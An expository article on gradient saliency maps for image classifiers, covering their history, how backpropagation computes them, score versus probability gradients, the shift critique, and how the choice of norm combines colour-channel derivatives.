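# Gradient saliency maps for image classifiers: pixel sensitivity, the choice of norm, and the lost sign

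## Background: image classifiers, class scores and derivatives

A gradient saliency map is an image with the same height and width as a given photograph. The brightness of each pixel shows how strongly a small change to the corresponding pixel in the photograph would alter the score that a neural network gives the photograph for one class, such as "dog". To make a map, a researcher differentiates the score with respect to every colour value in the photograph and reduces each pixel's three colour derivatives to a single non-negative number. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls this method "Vanilla Gradient" and places it in a wider family of methods also known as sensitivity maps, pixel attribution and feature relevance.

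### From a photograph to a list of scores

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A computer stores each pixel of a colour image as three numbers, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue). In the common 8-bit format, each number lies between 0 (none of that colour) and 255 (the maximum). A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and therefore 50,176 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. We can write these as one list, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with $n = 150{,}528$. Each pixel has three entries in this list, and so three derivatives, which must be combined by some rule to give one brightness per pixel.

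An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a much shorter one, with one number for each class. The classifiers at issue here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit:

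$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$$

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive weighted sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs agree well with human labels for a large set of images. After that, the weights stay fixed and only the image varies.

Without the kink in the ReLU, any number of layers would collapse into a single layer of weighted sums. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, illustrates this limitation with points of one class in a disk and points of another class in a ring around it. The best straight boundary found in a search over 2,000 directions classified 74.2% of the points correctly, while a network with four ReLU units in its middle layer classified all of them correctly.

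Networks for images usually begin with convolutional layers, where each unit takes its inputs from a small patch of the image and every patch uses the same set of weights. A 3 × 3 pixel filter on a colour image has 27 weights, one per pixel for each of the three colour channels, whatever the size of the image. Each unit still computes a weighted sum, so everything below applies unchanged. But a full network can have so many weights that nobody can tell from reading them why it assigned a photograph to a particular class. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters to distinguish 1,000 classes, using 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

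The last layer has one unit per class. The number it produces for class $c$ is the class score $S_c(x)$, which many authors call the logit. A class score can be any number, positive or negative, and has no meaning as a probability. The softmax function turns the whole list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

With three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Each probability depends on all the scores, so the probability of "dog" can rise only because the score for "cat" has fallen. Differentiating the probability therefore gives a different result from differentiating the score.

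### Partial derivatives and the gradient

The partial derivative of the class score with respect to one input value, written $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes and all the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives, taken at one particular image $x_0$:

$$\nabla S_c(x_0) = \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_n} \right) \Bigg|_{x = x_0}$$

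The gradient has one entry for each colour value in the image, so its entries can be arranged in the same grid as the pixels. An entry's sign shows whether the class score rises or falls as that colour value increases, and its size shows how fast.

For example, a small network might have two inputs, two ReLU units $h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$, and the score $S = 3h_1 + 5h_2$. At the input (0.5, 0.2), the first unit gives 0.8, the second gives 0, and the score is 2.4. Only the first unit is active, so the gradient of $S$ is (6, −3). Raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.51 therefore raises the score by 0.06, to 2.46.

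At the input (0.2, 0.5), the same network has the gradient (−5, 5). Now only the second unit is active, and raising $x_1$ lowers the score. A gradient thus describes a network at one image, and a different image can switch other units on and reverse the sign of an entry. Without ReLUs or another nonlinear function, each class score would have the same gradient at every image, so one map per class would be enough for all images.

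Taken together, the derivatives give a prediction for any small change $d$ to the image:

$$S_c(x_0 + d) \approx S_c(x_0) + \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\, d_i$$

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, defines saliency as the coefficient in this approximation. In the toy network, the approximation is exact until a ReLU switches on or off, but in a network with hundreds of thousands of units, some may switch after a very small step.

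Derivatives also depend on units of measurement. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, a description of software for differentiating small networks, advise normalising the inputs first, because otherwise the sizes of the derivatives may reflect only the scale of each variable. This is a problem for a table with columns for age and income. It mostly doesn't affect images, because all colour values share one scale, although some software rescales the three channels by slightly different factors.

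### What people want from a saliency map

An image classifier can give the correct answer by relying on something irrelevant in the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network trained to recognise cars. The body of the car is a robust cue, one that still works when the surroundings change. A highway in the background is an accidental cue, because it often appears with cars in the training photographs but is not part of what makes something a car. Nothing in ordinary training prevents a network from relying on the highway, and measuring accuracy on test images from the same collection will not reveal the problem, because those images have highways in them too. People therefore want a way to check which parts of the image a classifier's answer depends on.

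Birchfield tested this with a deliberately planted cue. Birchfield started with a network that told cats from cars in small photographs, trained on 300 of each, then painted a 5-by-5-pixel white square into the top-left corner of every car image in the training set and trained a second network on the altered set. The second network classified 98.0% of test images correctly with the square and 63.0% without it, while the original network's accuracy was 83.5% and 86.5%, respectively. On images with the square, the brightest point of the saliency map fell inside the square 96% of the time for the second network and never for the original.

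The second network's map still peaked in the corner on 56% of clean images, which have nothing there. This follows from the definition. The derivative measures how much the score would change if that spot changed, and whitening the corner would change this network's score a lot.

The test is about as favourable as possible, since Birchfield knew what the cue was and exactly where to look for it. No one has that knowledge for a classifier in real use. *Saliency Maps* describes the lack of a ground truth as the big issue with all methods of this kind, because a reader can reject only maps that are plainly absurd, and even those without much confidence.

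Saliency maps can also be used to locate objects. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) reasoned that the pixels with the largest derivatives should tend to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects with a network trained only on class labels. In that year's ImageNet localisation contest, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on boxes. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, although the method was much less accurate than one trained to locate them.

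### How the gradient became an explanation

Researchers were differentiating small networks with respect to their inputs long before anyone did it with ImageNet photographs. A typical network of the 1990s had a modest number of inputs, each a named, measured quantity, and researchers often wanted to know which ones they could remove. Pizarroso and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek for the method of partial derivatives, and 1994 work by Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete for its use in finding irrelevant inputs. They call each derivative a "sensitivity", hence the name sensitivity analysis. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) mentions medical diagnosis and ecological modelling among the fields that used it.

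These early studies mostly assessed an input across a whole dataset, for instance by its average sensitivity over all the examples. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, stresses that this kind of global screening should be kept separate from saliency maps, which concern one example at a time. The distinction matters in practice because an input can affect the output for every example and still have an average sensitivity near zero, if raising its value increases the output for half the examples and decreases it for the other half.

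Neural network researchers also used the term "saliency map" in the 1990s, with another meaning. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a network on PET scans, which are three-dimensional images of brain activity. The network learned from 64 scans, eight from each of eight people, to predict how fast the person's eyes had been moving. They defined the saliency of a point in the brain as how much the network's training error increased when that point was removed from the input. This gave a single map for the whole dataset, based on training error rather than the derivative of a score. The map highlighted the visual cortex, in agreement with other analyses of the same data.

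Explaining a classifier one example at a time began with kernel classifiers, which score a new input by adding up its weighted similarities to stored training examples. In 2001 Golland, in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, asked how to make an example look more like the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible. The best direction of change is the gradient of the classifier function for two common similarity measures, the linear and the Gaussian, but generally not for polynomial ones. Golland applied the method to the shape of the hippocampus, a brain structure, in people with schizophrenia and a comparison group, and coloured the surface to show where it would have to move inwards or outwards to resemble the other group's. Most of the change was in the bulbous head of the hippocampus.

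*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, preprint 2009, journal version 2010) gave a general definition of an explanation based on the gradient. For a classifier with two classes, it defined the explanation of a single decision as the gradient of the class probability at that input, keeping the sign of every entry. One example used a classifier that separated twos from eights in 16×16-pixel images of handwritten digits. The explanation in this case is itself a small image that shows where one would have to add or remove ink to turn a two into an eight.

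Their main application was in chemistry, and it is the best argument for explaining decisions one by one. They trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using 6,512 compounds and counts of 142 molecular substructures. One of these substructures, the epoxide, generally makes a molecule mutagenic. The derivative for epoxides was positive for almost all epoxide-containing compounds outside the steroid family, but slightly negative for almost all epoxide-containing steroids. Chemists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to the effect, but the classifier was not given this information. A single ranking of the 142 substructures for the whole dataset would have hidden the exception.

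The success of Krizhevsky's network in 2012 increased the need for explanations. Such networks are hard to interpret, according to Bau's course notes *Salience Maps* (2024), because the computation is long and the inputs are pixels, which mean little on their own, unlike "age" or "heart rate" in a medical table. Zeiler and Fergus addressed this problem by sliding a small grey square across the image and recording how far the class score dropped at each position. Their method is easy to understand but takes hundreds of runs of the network per image, whereas the gradient needs only one backward pass.

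In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of a class score with respect to the image's pixels for a network much like Krizhevsky's, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They called the result an image-specific class saliency map and noted that Baehrens and colleagues had already used a similar technique. Most later accounts credit the map to Simonyan and colleagues, although Bau wonders whether the method is "too simple to be credited to any specific researcher".

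The definition has changed little since. Birchfield's textbook, which an AI model condensed from course notes at the University of Washington, defines the saliency map as the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every input pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as the earliest gradient-based method.

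## How the map is computed, and which score is differentiated

### The argument from linear models

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They started from the simplest possible classifier, a linear one, which has one weight for each colour value:

$$S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$$

The case for using gradients to measure pixel importance has two premises. The first is that the size of a weight in a linear classifier shows how important the corresponding pixel is for the class. The second is that a deep network, although far from linear overall, is close to its first-order Taylor approximation near a given image $x_0$, where the derivatives of the score at $x_0$ take the place of the weights. If both premises hold, the size of a derivative shows how important the pixel is for the class in that image.

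The second premise is sound for a small enough neighbourhood, although the neighbourhood may be very small. The first premise, that the size of a weight measures importance, is the one open to dispute. Take the linear score $S = 5x_1 + x_2$ and an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 10$. The whole score of 10 comes from $x_2$, yet $x_1$ has a weight five times as large. The weight gives how much the score would change if $x_1$ changed, and whether that counts as importance depends on what the person asking wants to know. Simonyan and colleagues treated the premise as obvious and did not argue for it. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) takes the product $w_i x_i$, not the weight alone, as the standard explanation of a linear model.

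Simonyan and colleagues also gave a second reading of the map, which does not need the disputed premise. By definition, a large derivative marks a pixel that has to change least to affect the score most. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, which is an empirical claim and may fail for a particular network. Textbooks still conflate the two readings. Birchfield, for example, goes straight from "a small change would most change the prediction" to a pixel the network is "looking at", although in the planted-square experiment the map often peaked in a corner with nothing to look at.

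### The backward pass

Backpropagation computes the derivatives of the score with respect to all 150,528 colour values in a single pass from the score back to the image. Estimating them by changing each value slightly would require running the network again for every value. Training uses the same procedure to determine how to adjust the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels.

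The pass starts at the chosen class score, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. At each layer, the software already has the derivatives of the score with respect to the layer's outputs, and it uses the chain rule to turn them into derivatives with respect to the layer's inputs. Simonyan and colleagues give the rules for the main types of layer:

- In a convolutional layer, each input value feeds several outputs, each through one weight of the filter. Its derivative is the sum of those outputs' derivatives, each multiplied by the weight in question. Over the whole grid, this amounts to another convolution, with the filter flipped horizontally and vertically.
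- A ReLU passes the derivative on unchanged if its input was positive in the forward pass, and otherwise replaces it with zero.
- A max-pooling layer shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The derivative goes entirely to the position that held the largest value. If a window contains 1, 4, 2 and 3, a slight increase in the 3 has no effect on the output, so its derivative is zero.

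The forward pass therefore has to record which ReLUs were active and which position held the maximum in each window. In a network built only from these layers, two photographs with the same record have the same gradient, even if their pixel values differ.

A network with two inputs is small enough to work by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2), \qquad S = h_1 - 3h_2$$

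At the input (1, 0.5), the two weighted sums are 1.5 and −0.5, so only the first unit is active and the score is 1.5. In the backward pass, the derivative of $S$ is 1 with respect to $h_1$ and −3 with respect to $h_2$. The first ReLU passes the 1 and the second blocks the −3. Multiplying the 1 by the first unit's weights gives the gradient (2, −1).

At the input (1, 1.5), both weighted sums are 0.5, so both units are active and the score is −1. Both units now contribute to the gradient, which is $1 \cdot (2, -1) + (-3) \cdot (-1, 1) = (5, -4)$. When $x_2$ passed 1, the second unit became active and the sensitivity to the first input jumped from 2 to 5, although the first input had not changed.

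### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two well-known methods, the deconvolutional network (deconvnet) and guided backpropagation, use almost the same backward pass but change the rule for the ReLU. Zeiler and colleagues proposed the deconvnet in 2011 as a way of learning from images without labels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to show which pattern in the input had caused a given unit of a trained network to respond. The deconvnet runs the layers in reverse, putting values back at the positions that won the max-pooling, applying a ReLU, and filtering with the flipped filters. As Simonyan and colleagues pointed out, the pooling and filtering steps are the same as in backpropagation. At the ReLU, however, the deconvnet removes negative values from the backward signal, regardless of whether the unit was active in the forward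 pass. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, lets a signal through only if it is positive and the unit was active.

For the small network above, the three rules give these results:

| Input | Gradient | Deconvnet rule | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 1.5) | (5, −4) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (0, 1) | (3, −3) | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |

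Only the gradient column describes how the score responds to small changes. The second unit lowers the score, so its backward signal is negative and both altered rules set it to zero. At (0, 1) only the second unit is active, so guided backpropagation returns zeros even though the score depends on both inputs.

The altered rules became popular because their images look much cleaner. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared all three methods on a photograph of a tabby cat, using VGG-16, a 16-layer network. They made maps for the highest-scoring class and for other classes picked at random. The gradient maps were noisy but changed a lot from class to class. The other two methods gave clear images that were almost the same for every class tested.

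Nie and colleagues base their explanation on a three-layer network with random weights. In that network, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image because it keeps only filters that responded positively to a patch of the image, and random filters that respond positively to a patch resemble it on average. The true gradient of the same network is random noise, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing. Adding max-pooling makes the deconvnet behave much like guided backpropagation. The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained weights, but it agrees with what Nie and colleagues saw in VGG-16. They also noted that the argument from linear models gives no reason to choose one of the three methods over the others, because a linear model has no ReLUs and all three methods coincide there.

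### The localisation test of 2013

In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest (ILSVRC-2013), Simonyan and colleagues used the map only as a starting point for drawing boxes around objects. Pixels above the map's 95th percentile gave examples of the object's colours, and pixels below the 30th percentile gave examples of the background's. A segmentation program, GraphCut, then used these colours to divide the image into foreground and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They needed the segmentation because the brightest pixels in the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face.

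They repeated the procedure for each of the network's five most probable classes. The top-5 error was 46.4%, well behind the winner's 29.9% but better than the 50.0% the same group had scored on the same data a year earlier with an older method trained on bounding boxes. Their network left the correct class out of its top five for 17.7% of the validation images, so badly placed boxes probably account for most of the 46.4%.

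The result is now of historical interest, and it came from the map and the colour segmentation together. Later work on the problem mostly uses class activation maps, which are coarse heatmaps computed from a late layer of the network. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) reports that the standard version of these maps, with a 50-layer network, gets both the class and the box right on the first guess for 47.69% of ImageNet images. The 2013 contest allowed five guesses, so the figures are not comparable.

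### Class score or probability

So far the quantity to differentiate has been the class score, or logit. The probability is an obvious alternative, since it is what most users see. Its gradient follows from the softmax. Taking the logarithm gives

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_k e^{S_k}$$

and differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

Because $\nabla \log P_c = \nabla P_c / P_c$, multiplying by $P_c$ yields

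$$\nabla P_c = P_c \left( \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k \right)$$

The gradient of the probability is thus proportional to the gradient of the class's own score minus the average gradient of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities.

A map of the class score and a map of the class probability can rank pixels in opposite orders. Suppose the scores for "dog", "cat" and "horse" are 3, 1 and 0, which give softmax probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Brightening pixel A raises all three scores at a rate of 2. Brightening pixel B raises the dog score at a rate of 0.5, lowers the cat score at a rate of 3 and doesn't change the horse score. In a map of the dog score, A is four times as bright as B. In a map of the dog probability, A is black, because raising all the scores equally changes no probability, while B has a value of about 0.35.

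Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score rather than the probability. They gave their reason when describing a different technique in the same paper, which generates an artificial image with a high score for a class. Maximising the probability can instead lower the scores of the other classes, and the images produced that way were not visually prominent. The same reasoning applies to maps meant to show what supports "dog" in itself, but not to maps meant to explain why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

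Most researchers still differentiate the score. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which studies how training affects the maps, does so, for example. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between the score and the probability as still debated. Sometimes the choice isn't deliberate. Wang and Wang note that classifiers in the PyTorch library usually come without the softmax, so people apply explanation tools to the score even when the tools' inventors had the probability in mind.

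A common argument for the score is that the other gradients shrink when the network is confident. *GAUGE* (2026), which describes a classifier for several kinds of data at once, some of which may be missing, chooses the score for this reason. The effect becomes clear if one separates class $c$ from its rivals in the formula:

$$\nabla P_c = P_c (1 - P_c) \left( \nabla S_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \nabla S_k \right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c}$$

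The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. At a probability of 0.999, the factor in front of the brackets is about 0.001, so the gradient is about a thousandth of the term inside them.

Software normally rescales a map before displaying it, which removes this factor because it is the same for every pixel in the map. The probability and its logarithm therefore give identical maps after rescaling. Consistent with this, Lerma and Lucas (2023) report in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that they could barely see a difference between the two with Grad-CAM, which makes a class activation map from gradients at one image. They did see a difference with a method that adds up gradients from a series of images, each with its own factor.

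The shrinking does cause trouble when comparing sensitivities between photographs, or when the gradients are too small to distinguish from numerical noise. The log-odds, $\log \frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$, avoid this because their gradient is exactly the expression in brackets. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces language models' outputs back to their training data, similarly prefers the log-odds because their gradient with respect to the scores does not vanish as the probability approaches 1.

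### A shift that changes the map but no prediction

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made a more fundamental objection to differentiating the score. Adding the same function $g(x)$ of the image to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged for every image, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But it changes the gradient of each score from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. Since $g$ is arbitrary, one can give the saliency map almost any appearance without changing any prediction.

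Subtracting the same function of the input from every class score can change the saliency map without changing the softmax probabilities. Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two class scores, $S_1 = 2x$ and $S_2 = -x$. The saliency of $x$ is 2 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. Subtracting $2x$ from both scores gives $S_1 = 0$ and $S_2 = -3x$. The difference between the scores is still $3x$, so the probability of class 1 is still $1/(1 + e^{-3x})$. But the saliency is now 0 for class 1 and 3 for class 2, so the class 1 map wrongly suggests that the input doesn't affect the classification.

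Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that a single score and its gradient are meaningless on their own. This is correct if the map is supposed to explain the classification, because the two networks in the example classify every input identically and with the same confidence. The conclusion is too strong for someone studying the internal workings of a particular network, since the two networks do compute different scores.

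Lerma and Lucas warn that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs and very different score gradients, but they do not report a measured case. Large accidental shifts are probably rare, because the derivatives of the usual training loss with respect to the class scores add up to zero for each image. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it. This keeps the average score over all classes fairly flat. Other training algorithms don't guarantee this, and somebody who wants to disguise a network can add a shift on purpose.

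If score gradients can be arbitrary, their tendency to highlight the object needs explaining. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the scores also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. One can read $e^{S_c(x)}$, up to a constant, as the probability density of image $x$ among images of class $c$. The score's gradient then points towards images more typical of the class. They predicted that the maps would improve as this model came closer to the real distribution of images.

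They tested the prediction on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An ordinary 18-layer network reached 78.01% accuracy. They trained a second network with an added term that improves the implicit model (72.20%), a third with a term that worsens it (74.87%), and a fourth with a penalty on large gradients (76.60%). Then they replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. The maps of the second and fourth networks preserved the most accuracy, and those of the third preserved the least. The order was the same when they used each network's maps to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs.

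The results match the prediction but do not establish the cause, because the term that improves the implicit model also penalises large gradients. The maps might therefore be better because the networks are smoother, rather than because their implicit models of images are better. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid score gradients, or at least to use networks trained in one of the two favourable ways.

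### Replies to the shift argument

The simplest fix is to differentiate a quantity that the shift cannot affect, such as the log-probability. In the example with two classes, its derivative for class 1 at $x = 0$ is 1.5 both before and after the shift. Another option is the difference between two scores, $S_1 - S_2$, whose derivative is 3 in both cases. Using the difference also shows more specifically what favours one class over a named rival. Researchers use similar contrasts to explain why a language model chose one word over another.

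Wang and Wang compared several contrasts of this kind for networks with many classes. One can subtract the gradient of the strongest rival, the plain average over all the other classes, or an average with the weights $\alpha_k$ from the formula above. The weighted average gives the same map as the probability, up to scale, so it takes only one backward pass. They tested the contrasts on nine ImageNet networks by changing every pixel very slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign. Following the weighted contrast raised both the probability of the target class and the accuracy, while following the plain score gradient raised the score without a matching rise in either.

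Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* and found the same pattern. They had to correct an equation, and learned from Wang and Wang that the actual limit on the change per pixel was 0.003 of the full range, three times the published figure. Part of the result follows from the definitions, since a small step along the gradient of a probability is bound to raise it. The informative finding is that a higher score translated poorly into better classification.

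A second test used Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs in which the network gave the second most probable species a probability above 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as favouring that second species. Its probability relative to the top species rose from an average of 0.288 to 0.461 with maps of the score, and to 0.759 with maps of the probability. Maps of the score looked similar for both species because they mostly showed features the two birds shared.

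Other evidence favours the score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) trained networks to assign any image containing a certain trigger pattern to a fixed class, then measured how much of the trigger each map highlighted. Gradient maps of the score located the trigger better than maps of the probability, although the gap narrowed as the number of classes grew. Neither choice was consistently better across the three datasets at highlighting pixels whose replacement restored the correct class. Contrastive gradients did worse than the benchmark's standard setup, which differentiates the score. A trigger acts mainly by raising one score, so this test may favour maps of the score.

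Oh and Noh instead add a second output layer to the network that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so that a shift common to all classes would change the answers. They compute class activation maps from this layer. With Grad-CAM on VGG-16, first-guess localisation accuracy on ImageNet rose from 37.04% to 44.68%, but with a 50-layer network it fell slightly, from 41.14% to 40.34%.

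None of these replies makes derivatives stable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also showed that one can add a small, rapid ripple, $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$, to the training loss (the negative log-probability when there is a single correct class). With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by up to 10. The shift argument is stronger than this one because it leaves the predictions exactly unchanged.

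### From the gradient to the picture

Each pixel has three derivatives, one per color channel, which Simonyan and colleagues reduced to one number by taking the largest absolute value (the ℓ∞ norm). They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. Averaging smooths out some noise, but the result is no longer the derivative at any one image.

Most software then rescales the values to the available brightness range. A few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the picture almost black, so many programs cap the values at the 99th percentile. If the cap is 1 and the largest value is 10, a pixel with a value of 0.5 appears at half brightness instead of a twentieth. The cap makes faint structure visible but hides differences among the strongest pixels. In a 224 × 224 map, about 500 pixels appear equally white. Because the software scales each image's map separately,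 equally bright pixels in two maps can have different sensitivities.

The computed gradient may also differ from the true gradient of the score. Some networks normalise each image using statistics of that same image, such as its median or its contrast, and a programmer may tell the software to treat these statistics as constants in the backward pass. For example, the score $S = x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$ has the true gradient (0.25, −0.25) at the input (1, 1). If the software treats the denominator as a constant, it returns (0.5, 0), which wrongly implies that doubling both inputs would raise the score.

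*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) measured the size of this error in a small convolutional network whose first layer normalises the image in this way. Over eight datasets of digits, letters and clothing, the approximate and exact maps ranked the pixels almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.97, but their magnitudes differed by about half to three quarters of the map's total size. For a change in the image's contrast, which the normalisation cancels out at that layer, the approximate gradient's prediction was off by 3.6 to 6.6 times the true value, while the exact gradient was correct. The approximate gradient is therefore fairly safe for showing which pixels matter most, but not for predicting how much the score will change. Batch normalisation in its usual form avoids the problem because it uses fixed statistics from the training data once training is over.

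## Turning three colour derivatives into one number: the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms

Simonyan and colleagues set each pixel's brightness to the largest of its three absolute derivatives. Other researchers add up the absolute values, or take the square root of the sum of the squares. Each rule is a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers, and different norms can rank the same pixels in different orders.

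Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wrote the rules as a single formula. For a class score $S$ and a pixel $p$ with the colour values $x_{p,c}$, the value of the map is

$$h_p = \left\| \left( \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right)_{c \in \{\text{red, green, blue}\}} \right\|_q$$

If we write $g = (g_1, g_2, g_3)$ for the pixel's three derivatives, the usual choices of $q$ are

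$$\|g\|_1 = |g_1| + |g_2| + |g_3|, \qquad \|g\|_2 = \sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + g_3^2}, \qquad \|g\|_\infty = \max_c |g_c|$$

All three norms discard the signs of the derivatives. A greyscale image has only one derivative per pixel, and all three norms give its absolute value, so the choice of norm matters only for colour images.

Samek and colleagues made maps with both $q = 2$ and $q = \infty$, but did not compare the two norms or argue for either. Simonyan and colleagues gave no argument for the maximum. Mucsányi and colleagues give the ℓ1 norm as the rule of SmoothGrad, a method that averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert (2021), in *Focused LRP*, used the ℓ1 norm on a network that detects morphed passport photographs, although they applied it after the second convolutional layer rather than to the colour channels. Mucsányi and colleagues call the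 aggregation of the channels "arbitrary" and count it among the simplifications that prevent a saliency map from being a fully accurate explanation. But the norm can be chosen in a principled way, by first deciding what counts as a small change in colour.

### The norm of a pixel and the norm of a whole gradient

Research on adversarial examples, which are images changed very slightly to make a network misclassify them, also uses gradient norms. In this research, the norm covers the whole gradient, which has 150,528 entries for a 224 × 224 photograph, and gives one number per image instead of one per pixel. That number indicates how easily a small change spread over the whole image can mislead the network.

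*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many common architectures before training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows as the square root of the number of input values. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of values and so doubles this norm. The norm of a single pixel's gradient does not grow this way, because that gradient always has three entries.

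The values of an ℓ1 saliency map sum to the ℓ1 norm of the whole gradient, and the largest value of an ℓ∞ map is the ℓ∞ norm of the whole gradient. The choice of $q$ matters far more for the whole image than for a single pixel, because the ℓ1 norm of $n$ numbers can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times their ℓ2 norm. This limit is 388 for the photograph and only 1.73 for a pixel's three colour derivatives.

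### The change in colour behind each norm

Simonyan and colleagues described a bright pixel as one that needs to change the least to affect the score the most. This description is incomplete until we say how to measure the size of a change in colour. Suppose the pixel's colour changes by $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2, \delta_3)$. To first order, the score changes by

$$g \cdot \delta = g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + g_3\delta_3$$

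If we allow every change with $\|\delta\|_r \le \varepsilon$, the largest possible change in the score is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_r \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|g\|_q, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Two norms related in this way are called dual. We can derive each of the three cases separately:

- Suppose the limit applies to the total change, $|\delta_1| + |\delta_2| + |\delta_3| \le \varepsilon$. Each unit of change in channel $c$ moves the score by at most $|g_c|$, so it is best to spend the whole budget on the channel with the largest derivative. The result is $\varepsilon \max_c |g_c|$, which is the ℓ∞ norm times $\varepsilon$.
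- Suppose the limit applies to the Euclidean distance between the old and new colours, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \delta_3^2} \le \varepsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g \cdot \delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The result is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.
- Suppose each channel has its own limit, $|\delta_c| \le \varepsilon$. Now the channels don't compete for a shared budget, so it is best to change every channel by the full $\varepsilon$, in the direction of its derivative's sign. The result is $\varepsilon(|g_1| + |g_2| + |g_3|)$, the ℓ1 norm times $\varepsilon$.

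An ℓ∞ limit on the change in colour leads to an ℓ1 map, and an ℓ1 limit leads to an ℓ∞ map, so the two are easy to confuse. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) gives the same three optimal steps for changes to a whole image. The optimal step changes every entry by the same amount when the limit is on each entry, follows the gradient when the limit is Euclidean, and changes only the one or few entries with the largest derivatives when the limit is on the total change.

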